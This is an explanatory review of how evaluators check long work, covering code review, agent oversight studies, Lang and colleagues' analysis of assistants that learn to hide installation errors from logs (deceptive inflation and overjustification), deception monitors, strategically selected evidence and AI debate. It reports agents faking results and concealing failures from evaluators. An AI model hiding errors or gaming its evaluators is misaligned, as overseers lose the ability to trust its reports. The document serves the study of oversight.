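In a study by Baum and colleagues, developers found an average of 3.7 defects in their first large review and 3.0 in their second. The researchers randomised which change came first, so a harder second change doesn't explain the drop. But the developers spent 21 minutes on the second review, compared with 30 on the first, and found slightly more defects per minute. Fatigue seems to have made them stop sooner rather than read less well. Another 37 people gave up during the large reviews, so those who finished may have been unusually persistent.

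Studies of long labelling jobs usually can't separate these effects. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Agreement also fell most steeply in the later batches. The researchers took this as a sign that people were labelling automatically, though the pattern was weak for one of the three.

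The texts could have caused part of the change. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label accounts for 60% of texts and the others for 20% each, the average rises to 1.8, even when every label is correct. A better test would place the same texts early and late in the job and count the errors. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports signs of fatigue after an hour, but those signs don't measure accuracy either.

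### Checking what an agent did

People now face the same problem with AI agents, whose runs can be much longer than a code change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Most of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, which keeps each check short but requires many checks.

Looking only at the end of a longer run is risky. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 runs and classified 6,967 mistakes, nearly three per run. Agents rarely noticed their own errors, and the runs often continued to look correct. Some runs that counted as successes had deleted data or faked the result.

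In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, obvious failures or hidden defects. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, so more time for such checks wouldn't have helped. Some saw evidence of a defect and misread it.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a technology company. In the first, participants used a web-browsing agent that displayed every step it took. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them got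 the right answer.

### More time, smaller pieces and summaries

More time probably helps, but it is hard to tell how much. Among the developers Baum and colleagues studied, review time was the strongest predictor of defects found, with about one more defect for every 15 extra minutes. At that rate, spending nine fewer minutes on the second large review would have led people to find about 0.6 fewer defects, close to the actual drop of 0.7. But people chose their own times, and careful reviewers may both take longer and find more. An experiment that assigned people different time limits for the same material would show how much the extra time itself helps.

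The benefit of splitting the material is less clear than the comparison of small and large changes suggests. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), developers reviewed either one change that mixed several purposes or the same work divided by purpose. Those with the divided version reported fewer false problems but didn't find more defects. The changes were small, so there may have been little overload to relieve. Dividing the work makes judgments easier to compare, as with summaries scored clause by clause, but the total amount of reading stays the same, and people still need enough time for all the pieces. Rearranging the code so that related parts stood together didn't reliably help Baum and colleagues' developers either.

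Summaries reduce the amount of reading. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarizing finished runs, with the full record still available.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 (39%) | 92% | 391 s |
| Text linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 83% | 390 s |
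| List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 100% | 525 s |

With the flowchart, people often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. People did best with the list, but they also spent the longest on it. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences.

The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new people judged finished runs using the full record alone or a version of it with a linked list of requirements and assumptions. Tasks and displays were balanced, half of the answers were wrong, and people had about five minutes for each. Accuracy was 72.9% with the plain record and 77.1% with the list, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

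The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that in those two judgments the list only kept them from rejecting right answers. With the list, people caught errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

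With so few people, the study can't rule out a moderate improvement or decline in accuracy. The extra confidence may have come partly from the green ticks beside requirements the agent reported meeting. The researchers had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so evaluators saw a tick even when that account was wrong.

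## Logs in which the judged system decides what is visible

An agent being judged can affect what an ordinary log shows, because it chooses the commands that write to the log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when an assistant learns from people who judge such logs. Their results come from proofs and small simulations, with no human participants.

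### An installation that fails silently

The assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only the log. Once the drivers are in place, the assistant can do one of three things:

- It can stop.
- It can install CUDA in the normal way, which logs either a success or an error.
- It can install CUDA with an extra instruction that discards error messages. A success still appears in the log, but a failure leaves no trace.

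The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA is worth 10. A failed installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further $r$ because the evaluator dislikes it. The whole run is therefore worth 11 if CUDA works, 1 if the assistant stops, −4 after a visible failure and $-4-r$ after a hidden one.

If the log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, the assistant either stopped or hid a failure. Let $h$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. Her estimate of what the run was worth is then

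$$(1-h)\times 1 + h\,(-4-r) = 1 - h(5+r) .$$

A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding a failure pays whenever $1-h(5+r)$ is greater than −4, which means

$$h < \frac{5}{5+r} .$$

If $r$ is 1, the threshold is 83%, so the evaluator will rate a silent log above an error message unless she is at least 83% sure that the silent log hides a failure. If $r$ is 5, the threshold falls to 50%. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect the threshold, because both ways of installing CUDA leave the same log when they work.

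Suppose that the installation works half the time, $r$ is 1 and the evaluator considers both explanations of a silent log equally likely.

| After installing the drivers | Average true return | Average return as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the evaluator's judgments produces an assistant that hides errors. If she instead puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%, hiding looks worth only 3.3 to her, and the assistant learns to log its errors. In simulations with many values of $r$ and $h$, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

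A belief of 50% may be reasonable at the start of training. But once the assistant always hides its errors, every silent log comes from a hidden failure, and the evaluator in this model still thinks half of them are harmless. Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly would correctly estimate the assistant's average return. Real evaluators might also grow suspicious over time, but only if they discover some of the failures.

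### When suspicion makes things worse

Greater suspicion helps in this case because installing CUDA is worth trying. If the installation worked only 10% of the time, the best choice would be to stop. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silent logs hide failures would rate stopping at −4.4, and she would rate an attempt with normal logging at its true value of −2.5. The assistant would therefore learn to attempt an installation that fails 90% of the time, because the error message shows that it isn't hiding anything.

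When the chance of success is below one in three, no level of suspicion leads to the right behaviour, because hiding errors always looks better than stopping. Hiding them leaves the same log when the installation fails and a better one when it works.

In a second example, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a package for calculations. The normal NumPy installation logs errors but not successes, so a log without errors can mean that it worked or that the assistant never tried. The assistant can also produce a detailed log that shows success, but the evaluator finds it tedious to read. Suppose that installing NumPy earns 5 points, a failure loses 1, a detailed log of a success subtracts 1, and the installation works half the time. The best choice is then the normal installation. But if the evaluator sees no errors and thinks there is more than a 30% chance that NumPy was installed,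 the assistant learns to stop after Python and get credit for NumPy anyway. If she thinks the chance is lower than that, the assistant learns to produce the detailed log.

The evaluator never rates the normal installation above stopping, because the two look the same when the installation works and the installation looks worse when it fails. Judging differently can't always solve such problems. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which no rule for choosing between the observations would lead training to the best behaviour.

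### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe these failures in general, Lang and colleagues compare two quantities for each run $s$. The true return $G(s)$ is what the run was worth. The *observed return* $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ is what the evaluator expects it was worth after seeing the log. The *overestimation error* and the *underestimation error* are

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\ G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big) .$$

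For a way of behaving $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be the average true and observed returns over all its runs, and let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ be the average errors. The two failures are defined by comparison with the truly best behaviour, $\pi^*$:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the evaluator overestimates $\pi$ more than $\pi^*$, and $\pi$ has the higher observed return. The assistant that hides errors is an example.
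- **Overjustification** means that the evaluator underestimates $\pi$ less than $\pi^*$, but $\pi$ has the lower true return. The assistant gives up something of value to avoid looking bad, as it does with the detailed log.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but the student has used the meeting badly because no time is left to discuss what to do next.

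Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. An agent can even inflate its performance by covering up bad luck. In one of the paper's examples, it learns behavior that conceals a bad starting position.

Their theorem states that training produces at least one of the two failures under these conditions:

1. The same events always produce the same log.
2. The evaluator compares logs by their observed returns, following the Bradley-Terry formula, and her belief about what a given log means doesn't change.
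3. The training program assumes that she saw everything, has unlimited comparisons, and finds a behaviour with the highest possible observed return.
4. That behaviour isn't truly the best, and the truly best behaviour $\pi^*$ doesn't have the highest observed return.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any behaviour, the average overestimation minus the average underestimation equals $J_{\text{obs}} - J$. Applying this to the trained behaviour $\pi$ and to $\pi^*$, and subtracting, gives

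$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi)\big] = \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big] .$$

Both brackets on the right are positive because $\pi$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but is worse, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive. A positive first bracket means deceptive inflation, and a positive second bracket means overjustification. In the first CUDA example, the equation is $1.5 + 0 = 1 + 0.5$.

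The theorem doesn't show how large the errors will be or how often its conditions hold in practice. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

### Why the errors don't average out

When a program cuts clips from a run at random, the agent can't tell which two seconds people will see. Some clips end just before a crash and others just before a recovery, so the errors partly cancel. A log's recording rule is also fixed, but the agent can choose actions that the rule leaves out.

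Training then favours behaviour that the evaluator overrates, because it selects by observed return, which is the true return plus the evaluator's error. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as an inequality. A worse behaviour can win only if the evaluator's error favours it over the best behaviour by at least the difference in their true returns. Hiding CUDA errors has a true return 0.5 points below that of the best behaviour, but the evaluator's error favours it by 1.5 points.

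The evaluator won't necessarily overestimate the assistant, but her errors always favour the trained behaviour over the best one. When she was too suspicious, for example, she underestimated stopping by 5.4 points, and training replaced it with a behaviour she judged correctly. Adding evaluators with the same beliefs wouldn't remove this bias.

The same problem can occur on video. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that moved between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The designers had set the camera's position and the hand was in full view, so a longer clip from the same angle might have looked just as convincing. The agent could learn this behavior without understanding cameras, because people preferred clips with the hand in that position and training made the position more common.

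The designers solved the problem by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge. These mistakes came from real people, unlike the mistakes in the CUDA example, but OpenAI doesn't report how often people made them or how much the lines helped. Wen and colleagues measured people's errors before and after the model's training, although their evaluators lacked time rather than access to the evidence.

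### Taking the evaluator's belief into account

If designers can't show the evaluator everything, they can try to model what she believes about the rest. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with the robot hand. An ordinary program infers from her approval that she likes a hand in front of the object. A program that models her belief that the hand was grasping the object can infer that she values grasping, and reward that instead.

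Lang and colleagues do this by changing what the program fits. It looks for true returns whose average, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs about each log, explains her choices. In the NumPy example, suppose she is 90% sure that a silent log means a quiet success, and her choices imply that such a log is worth 5.5 points. Other logs, about which she has no doubt, show that stopping after Python is worth 1. If a quiet success is worth $x$, then

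$$0.9x + 0.1 \times 1 = 5.5 ,$$

so $x$ is 6, which is correct.

The CUDA example can't be solved this way, even if the program knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to discard errors, so the evaluator's choices show only the average value of the two kinds of success. If she thinks they're equally likely and the average is 10, the program can't tell whether each is worth 10, or whether success with normal logging is worth 0 and success with error messages turned off is worth 20. If it picks the second set of values, the assistant will again turn off error messages. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. Asking her more questions can't reduce it, because she would give the same answers under either set of values.

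The researchers tested the repair on four versions of the two examples, using a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of them. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained there too. The program also received the evaluator's exact beliefs and the exact probability of each choice, which it wouldn't have with people.

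Lang and colleagues prove that a slightly wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs leads to only slightly wrong returns if there is no ambiguity. When there is ambiguity, some of the returns that fit her answers can lead to worse behaviour than ignoring her beliefs altogether. As an alternative, they mention having people inspect some runs in full, which costs more, and judge the rest from the log.

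### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré assume that an evaluator thinks about a few *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. Her score for the code is the sum of the values she puts on the features she believes it has. They make this assumption because people who read a log don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events behind it.

Suppose she gives a valid program 1 point because she overlooks its security flaw. If she never notices a flaw in any program, her scores contain no information about how much she minds flaws, and the program that learns from her could even infer that she likes them. But suppose she notices a flaw in another valid program and gives it −9. If the learning program has a record of what she noticed each time, it can infer that a flaw she notices lowers her score by 10 points and correct the first score to −9,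 so the flaw she overlooked does not spoil the result.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that the evaluator believes she has seen are varied enough to reconstruct every combination that can occur. Background knowledge can also help. In one of their examples, a hand presses a button on a 2-by-2 grid, and the evaluator looks from below, so she can see a sideways gap between hand and button but not a gap in depth. If the program starts with the information that only pressing can earn a reward and that the scene's orientation doesn't matter, it can learn from the gaps she sees how she would judge those she can't.

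Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré also prove that a broader model will do. It must be able to represent everything that the true model of the evaluator can, and it must leave no ambiguity. They suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model as the list of features:

1. Show the AI model only what the evaluator saw.
2. Learn which patterns in its internal activity predict her scores.
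3. Show it the complete run and score the run using the same patterns.

If the evaluator liked a log because the task appeared to succeed, the program should learn that she values success, so it can give a low score when the complete run shows a failure. Ordinary training can get this wrong because the reward model learns from complete runs while the evaluator sees only part of each.

This version works only for information missing from the log. If the evaluator sees the evidence but misunderstands it, the AI model has to misunderstand it in the same way. Lang and Forré suggest asking it to think like a typical human evaluator or using a less capable version from earlier in its training, but they consider this the most speculative part of the proposal. They report no experiments.

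A model of beliefs also needs to cover the right kind of belief. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes the hidden facts that Lang and colleagues study from wrong predictions about later consequences. Those predictions are closer to people's beliefs about what happens after a clip. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines whether an assistant's action gives a person less information than another action would have, regardless of whether the evaluator's error is favourable. Discarding error messages is an example of such an action, because the person would have learned more if the messages had been kept.

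### Measuring beliefs or checking the full record

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure called *belief misalignment*. It adds up how far a listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation, subtracts the same total from before it, and divides by the number of statements the speaker made. Suppose a buyer's belief that a leaking roof is sound rises from 50% to 80% over three statements. The misalignment is $(0.8 - 0.5)/3 = 0.1$ per statement. To calculate it, researchers need to know both the truth and what the listener believes.

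Li and colleagues object that methods based on explicit beliefs are impractical for open-ended tasks because someone must specify those beliefs by hand. They instead train a second AI system, a monitor, to read the complete record and point out deception. A verifier checks each accusation, and the agent loses reward for those it confirms. In the first CUDA example, hiding errors looks 1 point better than logging them, and half of the runs end in a hidden failure. A penalty of more than 2 points for each exposed failure would therefore give hiding errors a lower average reward than logging them.

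The paper proves that the agent and the monitor will both be honest in any stable outcome if the penalties are large enough, the verifier's errors are small enough, and some honest behaviour is truly the best. It also reports tests of the method on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in role-playing, web search and shopping tasks. The method reduced deception in the role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative, and it raised the rate of success without deception on the shopping tasks by 39.8%. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one.

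The monitor needs a record that the agent can't edit. In the CUDA example, the monitor would have to see the commands, including the instruction to discard errors. The verifier can also make mistakes. If it accepts a false explanation for why a log shows no errors, the agent can learn to produce that explanation.

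## Excerpts picked by an interested party

Someone with an honest record can mislead an evaluator without changing it, just by choosing which part she sees. Suppose a company films five clips of its robot, and the quality of a clip is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A clip drawn at random has an average quality of 0.5, while the best of $k$ clips has an average quality of

$$\frac{k}{k+1},$$

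which is 0.83 for five clips. An evaluator who takes the best clip for a typical one overestimates the robot by a third of the scale, even if she judges the clip perfectly.

If she knows that the company picked the best of five clips, she can subtract 0.33 and be right on average. But she needs to know how many clips the company chose from. The best of twenty averages 0.95, so if she assumes five when there were twenty, she still overestimates by 0.12.

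She may not need a correction if she only wants to rank several robots and every company shows its best clip of five. The ranking can still be wrong if some robots are more erratic than others. Suppose one robot's scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 and another's from 0 to 1. The first robot is better on average, by 0.6 to 0.5, but its best clip of five averages 0.67 and the erratic robot's averages 0.83.

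### Teachers who chose their own lessons

In *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel*, Ho and Kane (2013) tested what happens to averages and rankings when people choose their own evidence. They used videos of lessons by 67 volunteer teachers in Hillsborough County, Florida. The 129 evaluators were 53 principals or assistant principals and 76 peers, teachers on leave from the classroom to observe others. Each evaluator gave 24 scores on the district's four-point scale for skills such as managing behaviour and leading discussion.

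Teachers scored higher on average when they chose the videos, but their ranking stayed much the same. Slides from the Best Foot Forward Project (2018), a later Harvard study of teachers' videos, report that scores for chosen lessons in Hillsborough also varied more and were more reliable. *Reliability* here means the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between teachers, rather than from the particular lesson or evaluator.

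Evaluators rarely used the top or bottom category, so the scale may have been too coarse to show some changes in rank. The teachers had also volunteered for a research project. A teacher whose job depended on the score might rehearse lessons or film many more, and some teachers would have more time for this than others.

The order of the videos also mattered, because an evaluator's good or bad impression of a teacher from the first few videos tended to linger. Someone who can't leave out a bad lesson might therefore still gain by putting it last.

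Brookings' *Using video to make classroom observations more fair* describes a randomised trial that the Harvard project then ran with 347 teachers and 108 administrators. Teachers in one group filmed their own lessons, 13 on average, and submitted the ones they liked. Their supervisors based an average of 2.85 formal observations on the submitted videos. The other group had observers in the classroom as usual.

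Outside evaluators also scored submitted and unsubmitted lessons without knowing which were which. Tom Kane, who led the project, told Earp in *The Research Files Episode 16* that the submitted lessons scored higher on average, and that the correlation between a teacher's scores on the two kinds of lesson was about 0.75. Kane concluded that schools can let teachers choose which lessons to submit and still identify those who are struggling.

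That seems right for teachers as a group, but with a correlation of 0.75, submitted lessons can still mislead about individuals. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the teachers who score in the lower half on their unsubmitted lessons would also do so on their submitted ones. The other 23% would look better than average. Some of them would switch halves only because scores are noisy, which also happens when nobody chooses the lessons.

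Surprisingly, the group that submitted videos got the same official final scores as the group with classroom visits. If lesson quality were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best three of 13 lessons would average 0.86. Supervisors knew that teachers had chosen the videos and may have marked them more strictly. Teachers may also prepare carefully for a visit, in which case the comparison group was also showing better lessons than usual. The trial doesn't separate these explanations.

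### Fifteen minutes or a whole lesson

The Hillsborough study also compared full lessons with their first 15 minutes. The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013), a brief on the research programme that included the study, reports that scoring the first 15 minutes was about 60% as reliable as scoring the full lesson and took a third of the viewing time.

If a full lesson has a reliability of 0.5, the first 15 minutes therefore has a reliability of about 0.3. Suppose three people each watch 15 minutes of a different lesson and their errors are independent. The reliability of their average is

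$$\frac{3 \times 0.3}{1 + 2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.56,$$

slightly better than one person watching 45 minutes.

The brief's estimates start from a reliability of 0.51 for one lesson scored by the teacher's administrator, then add another 45 minutes of observation.

| Who watches the extra 45 minutes | Reliability |
|---|---|
| The same administrator, a second lesson | 0.58 |
| Another administrator from the school, a second lesson | 0.67 |
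| Three peers, 15 minutes each | 0.67 |

Most of the gain came from new evaluators, because scores varied more between evaluators than between lessons. Splitting the time three ways was no better than giving it all to one new administrator.

These figures leave out a drawback of short segments, which is that evaluators often saw no evidence about some of the skills on the form in the first 15 minutes. The MET project therefore recommends at least one or two full lessons. If a teacher always explains well at the start and never checks what pupils have understood at the end, three people who watch three openings will agree with each other and miss the problem. Reliability also doesn't guarantee that the scores measure what matters. In one of the MET project's comparisons, scores from four full observations by two trained people correlated at only 0.14 with gains on state tests.

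### When a chosen sample is better evidence

Lessons chosen by teachers gave more reliable scores, which may seem odd. Once an evaluator has corrected for the higher average, reliability depends on how much the quality of the selected clip still varies by luck. In the robot example, the standard deviation of quality is 0.29 for a random clip and 0.14 for the best of five. An evaluator who knows how the clip was chosen can therefore make a better estimate from the company's favourite clip than from a random one, if robots differ only by a fixed amount that applies to all their clips.

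Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, give a general condition for when selection helps. Let $F(x\mid\theta)$ be the probability that a clip scores $x$ or less when the true quality is $\theta$, and let $f$ be the corresponding density. Their condition concerns the *reverse hazard rate*,

$$r(x\mid\theta) = \frac{f(x\mid\theta)}{F(x\mid\theta)} .$$

Showing the best of $k$ clips multiplies this rate by $k$. Selection that the evaluator expects makes the evidence more accurate if, for any $x' > x$ and $\theta' > \theta$,

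$$\frac{r(x'\mid\theta')}{r(x\mid\theta')} \ge \frac{r(x'\mid\theta)}{r(x\mid\theta)} .$$

The inequality holds when a score is the true quality plus normally distributed noise. Showing the best of five clips instead of a random one then reduces the standard deviation of the noise by about a third. If the inequality is always reversed, selection makes the evidence less accurate.

An earlier draft of *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) uses the Gumbel distribution as a dividing line. This distribution describes extremes such as the highest flood of a year. The best of five Gumbel draws is higher than a single draw on average but has exactly the same spread, so an evaluator who corrects for the shift neither gains nor loses. Selection can hurt her when the distribution has thick tails, which make very large strokes of luck more common.

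Suppose a teacher's lessons score exactly what she deserves, except that luck changes the score of one lesson in ten by 10 points.

| Kind of luck | Standard deviation, random lesson | Standard deviation, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| One lesson in ten goes 10 points worse | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| One lesson in ten goes 10 points better | 3.0 | 4.9 |

In the first case, the teacher almost always has a normal lesson to submit, so selection removes the bad luck. In the second, she has a 41% chance of having at least one lucky lesson, and the evaluator can't tell whether the submitted lesson is a lucky one. The higher reliability in Hillsborough would make sense if accidents spoiled lessons there more often than they improved them, but nobody seems to have checked this.

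The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* applies the theory to exams, where letting the candidate choose questions from a larger batch can be a better test than asking random ones.

However, all of this assumes that the evaluator wants to know the general level of performance. If she wants to know how often a robot breaks cups, selection removes the evidence she needs, and no correction can recover it. The best clip of five will almost always show a safe run, whether the robot breaks a cup one time in ten or one time in three.

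The published version of *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio and Ottaviani, 2021) also considers trials in which each side's lawyers can remove some jurors. Clips could be selected the same way. Suppose the company removes the two worst of its five clips and a rival removes the two best. The evaluator sees the middle one, which has an average quality of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19. She doesn't need to correct for the selection, and the clip is a better guide than a random one.

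But the company would use one of its removals on the clip with the broken cup. Letting a rival add clips helps more with rare failures, because a rival who has watched the whole run can include that clip, which a random draw would probably miss.

### Sentences chosen to support an answer

AI systems can do this kind of selection on text. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) describes programs that searched a passage for the sentence that best supported a given answer, whether or not the answer was right. The questions came from two collections of multiple-choice English exams for Chinese students. RACE had written passages and four possible answers per question, and DREAM had dialogues and three answers.

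Each program was assigned an answer and selected sentences to make a second program, the judge model, more likely to give that answer. The judge model answered questions from whatever text it received. One kind of program tested every sentence on the judge model and kept the one that most raised the probability of the assigned answer. Another kind learned to predict which sentences would have that effect.

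Perez and colleagues then showed people the question, the possible answers and a single selected sentence, without the rest of the passage. They used 100 questions from each collection and collected answers from five people for each combination of question, assigned answer and selector. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the answer the sentence was meant to support.

| Who chose the sentence | RACE, right answer | RACE, wrong answer | DREAM, right answer | DREAM, wrong answer |
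|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence shown | 52.5 | 15.8 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
| A person | 75.1 | 30.4 | 84.9 | 33.5 |
| A program that predicted the judge model's answer | 74.6 | 31.1 | 77.3 | 36.3 |
| A program that tried every sentence on a larger judge model | 71.0 | 29.9 | 79.4 | 38.7 |

On RACE, a single real sentence from the passage raised the share of people who chose a given wrong answer from about 16% to 31%. Because the sentence was real, checking it against the passage wouldn't have exposed the problem. Right answers were easier for both people and programs to support, presumably because the passages contained better evidence for them.

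The judge models were easier to fool than people. For one dialogue about how the world may change in the next 50 years, the selectors found a sentence for each of the three possible answers that made the larger judge model more than 99% confident in that answer. On RACE, sentences chosen by trial and error on the smaller judge model persuaded people less often than sentences chosen by prediction. Perez and colleagues suggest that trial and error may find quirks of the judge model that don't affect people.

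These systems were weak by today's standards. Even with the full passage, the larger judge model answered only 69.4% of the RACE questions correctly. But the systems already matched people at choosing misleading sentences, and a current model would probably do better.

In a second experiment, a different selector chose sentences to support each possible answer, and people saw all of the chosen sentences together. These sentences made up about a fifth of the passage, an average of 3.3 out of 18.2 on RACE and 2.4 out of 12.2 on DREAM.

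| What people read | Correct, RACE | Correct, DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| The full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |
| No passage | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| The opening sentences | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| Sentences chosen by a person | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Sentences most similar to the question (average of two programs) | 69.5% | 78.3% |
| Sentences from competing selectors (average of eight programs) | 69.8% | 77.8% |

Combining the competing selections undid much of the damage a single biased selector can do. But the competing selectors did no better on average than simple programs that looked for sentences resembling the question and favoured no answer. Perez and colleagues emphasise that people kept about 90% of their accuracy while reading a fifth of the text. That figure is itself somewhat selective, because it comes from the best of the eight selectors on each collection, and the selector that was best on DREAM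 was only average on RACE.

### Letting the two sides answer each other

Competing selectors can help a judge more when each one sees what the other has shown. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped a person could judge the argument even when the question was too hard to answer alone.

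"AI Safety via Debate" reports a very simple test of debate using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. It recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% when two players took turns choosing which six to reveal, one supporting the true digit and the other a false one. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

The players could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them, and one inked pixel in the wrong place may be enough to rule out a digit. Text is less clear-cut because people have to interpret it, and an opponent can offer a different interpretation. The judge also wasn't a person, so the test shows only that having opponents select the evidence can help a judge that reads it consistently.

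The first results with people and long texts were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who hadn't read the whole text, then tried to pick the right answer. The arguments didn't make them more accurate, but excerpts that people had selected from the text, shown in a comparison condition, did. A second study by Parrish and colleagues that year added a round of counter-arguments, and people still performed about the same with the arguments as without them.

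Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a much better result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models had a story and argued for different answers over several rounds, while a human judge saw only the parts of the story that the models quoted. A program marked each quotation as verified if its words appeared in the story. Judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers.

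Selected quotations would probably have produced much of that 28-point gain even without an opponent. Khan and colleagues also tested *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. People's accuracy was about ten points lower than with debate, but still well above 60%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap when people did the arguing, with 84% accuracy for debate and 74% for consultancy.

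### Why some debates helped

The failures and successes differ in several ways, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most. Counter-arguments can't be the whole explanation, because Parrish and colleagues' second study had them too.

Verified quotations probably helped. A person who can't see the source has no other way to tell a real quotation from an invented one, and the model that Wen and colleagues trained to win approval from hurried evaluators invented evidence. Verification doesn't stop a debater from quoting a real sentence out of context, which was enough to mislead people in Perez and colleagues' first experiment. To catch that, the judge depends on the opponent to quote the sentence that comes next, so a debate with only one of these safeguards leaves an obvious way to cheat.

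The skill of the debaters may also matter. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive partly by having them write several drafts of an argument and keeping the one that a scoring model preferred. Selecting the best of several attempts also inflates a company's demonstration, but here both sides did it, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The reason may be that true answers have more good evidence to find, so a thorough search helps the honest side more. Perez and colleagues' selectors also did better with right answers than with wrong ones.

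This advantage depends on the question. In these studies, both debaters had read the text that contained the answer, and a sentence or two from it was often enough to settle the question. If the evidence consists of hundreds of small details, as with a theme that runs through a novel, a few short quotations may leave both sides looking equally plausible. The honest side may also lose if neither debater has the decisive evidence, such as when the log never recorded a failed installation.

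### AI-selected evidence since 2025

More recent experiments have moved from stories to factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after hearing from either two AI advisers on opposite sides or one adviser alone. Their judgments were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Debate helped people who started with mainstream views more than it helped sceptics. Unlike the people who judged debates about an unfamiliar story, these evaluators already had opinions that an adviser could appeal to.

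An AI system can also cause errors by adding its own conclusion to the evidence it selects. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI-written text with the help of an AI assistant, which made them more accurate overall. But when the assistant displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much, including when it was wrong. They were better at deciding when to trust it when it showed only search results and the evidence it had found.

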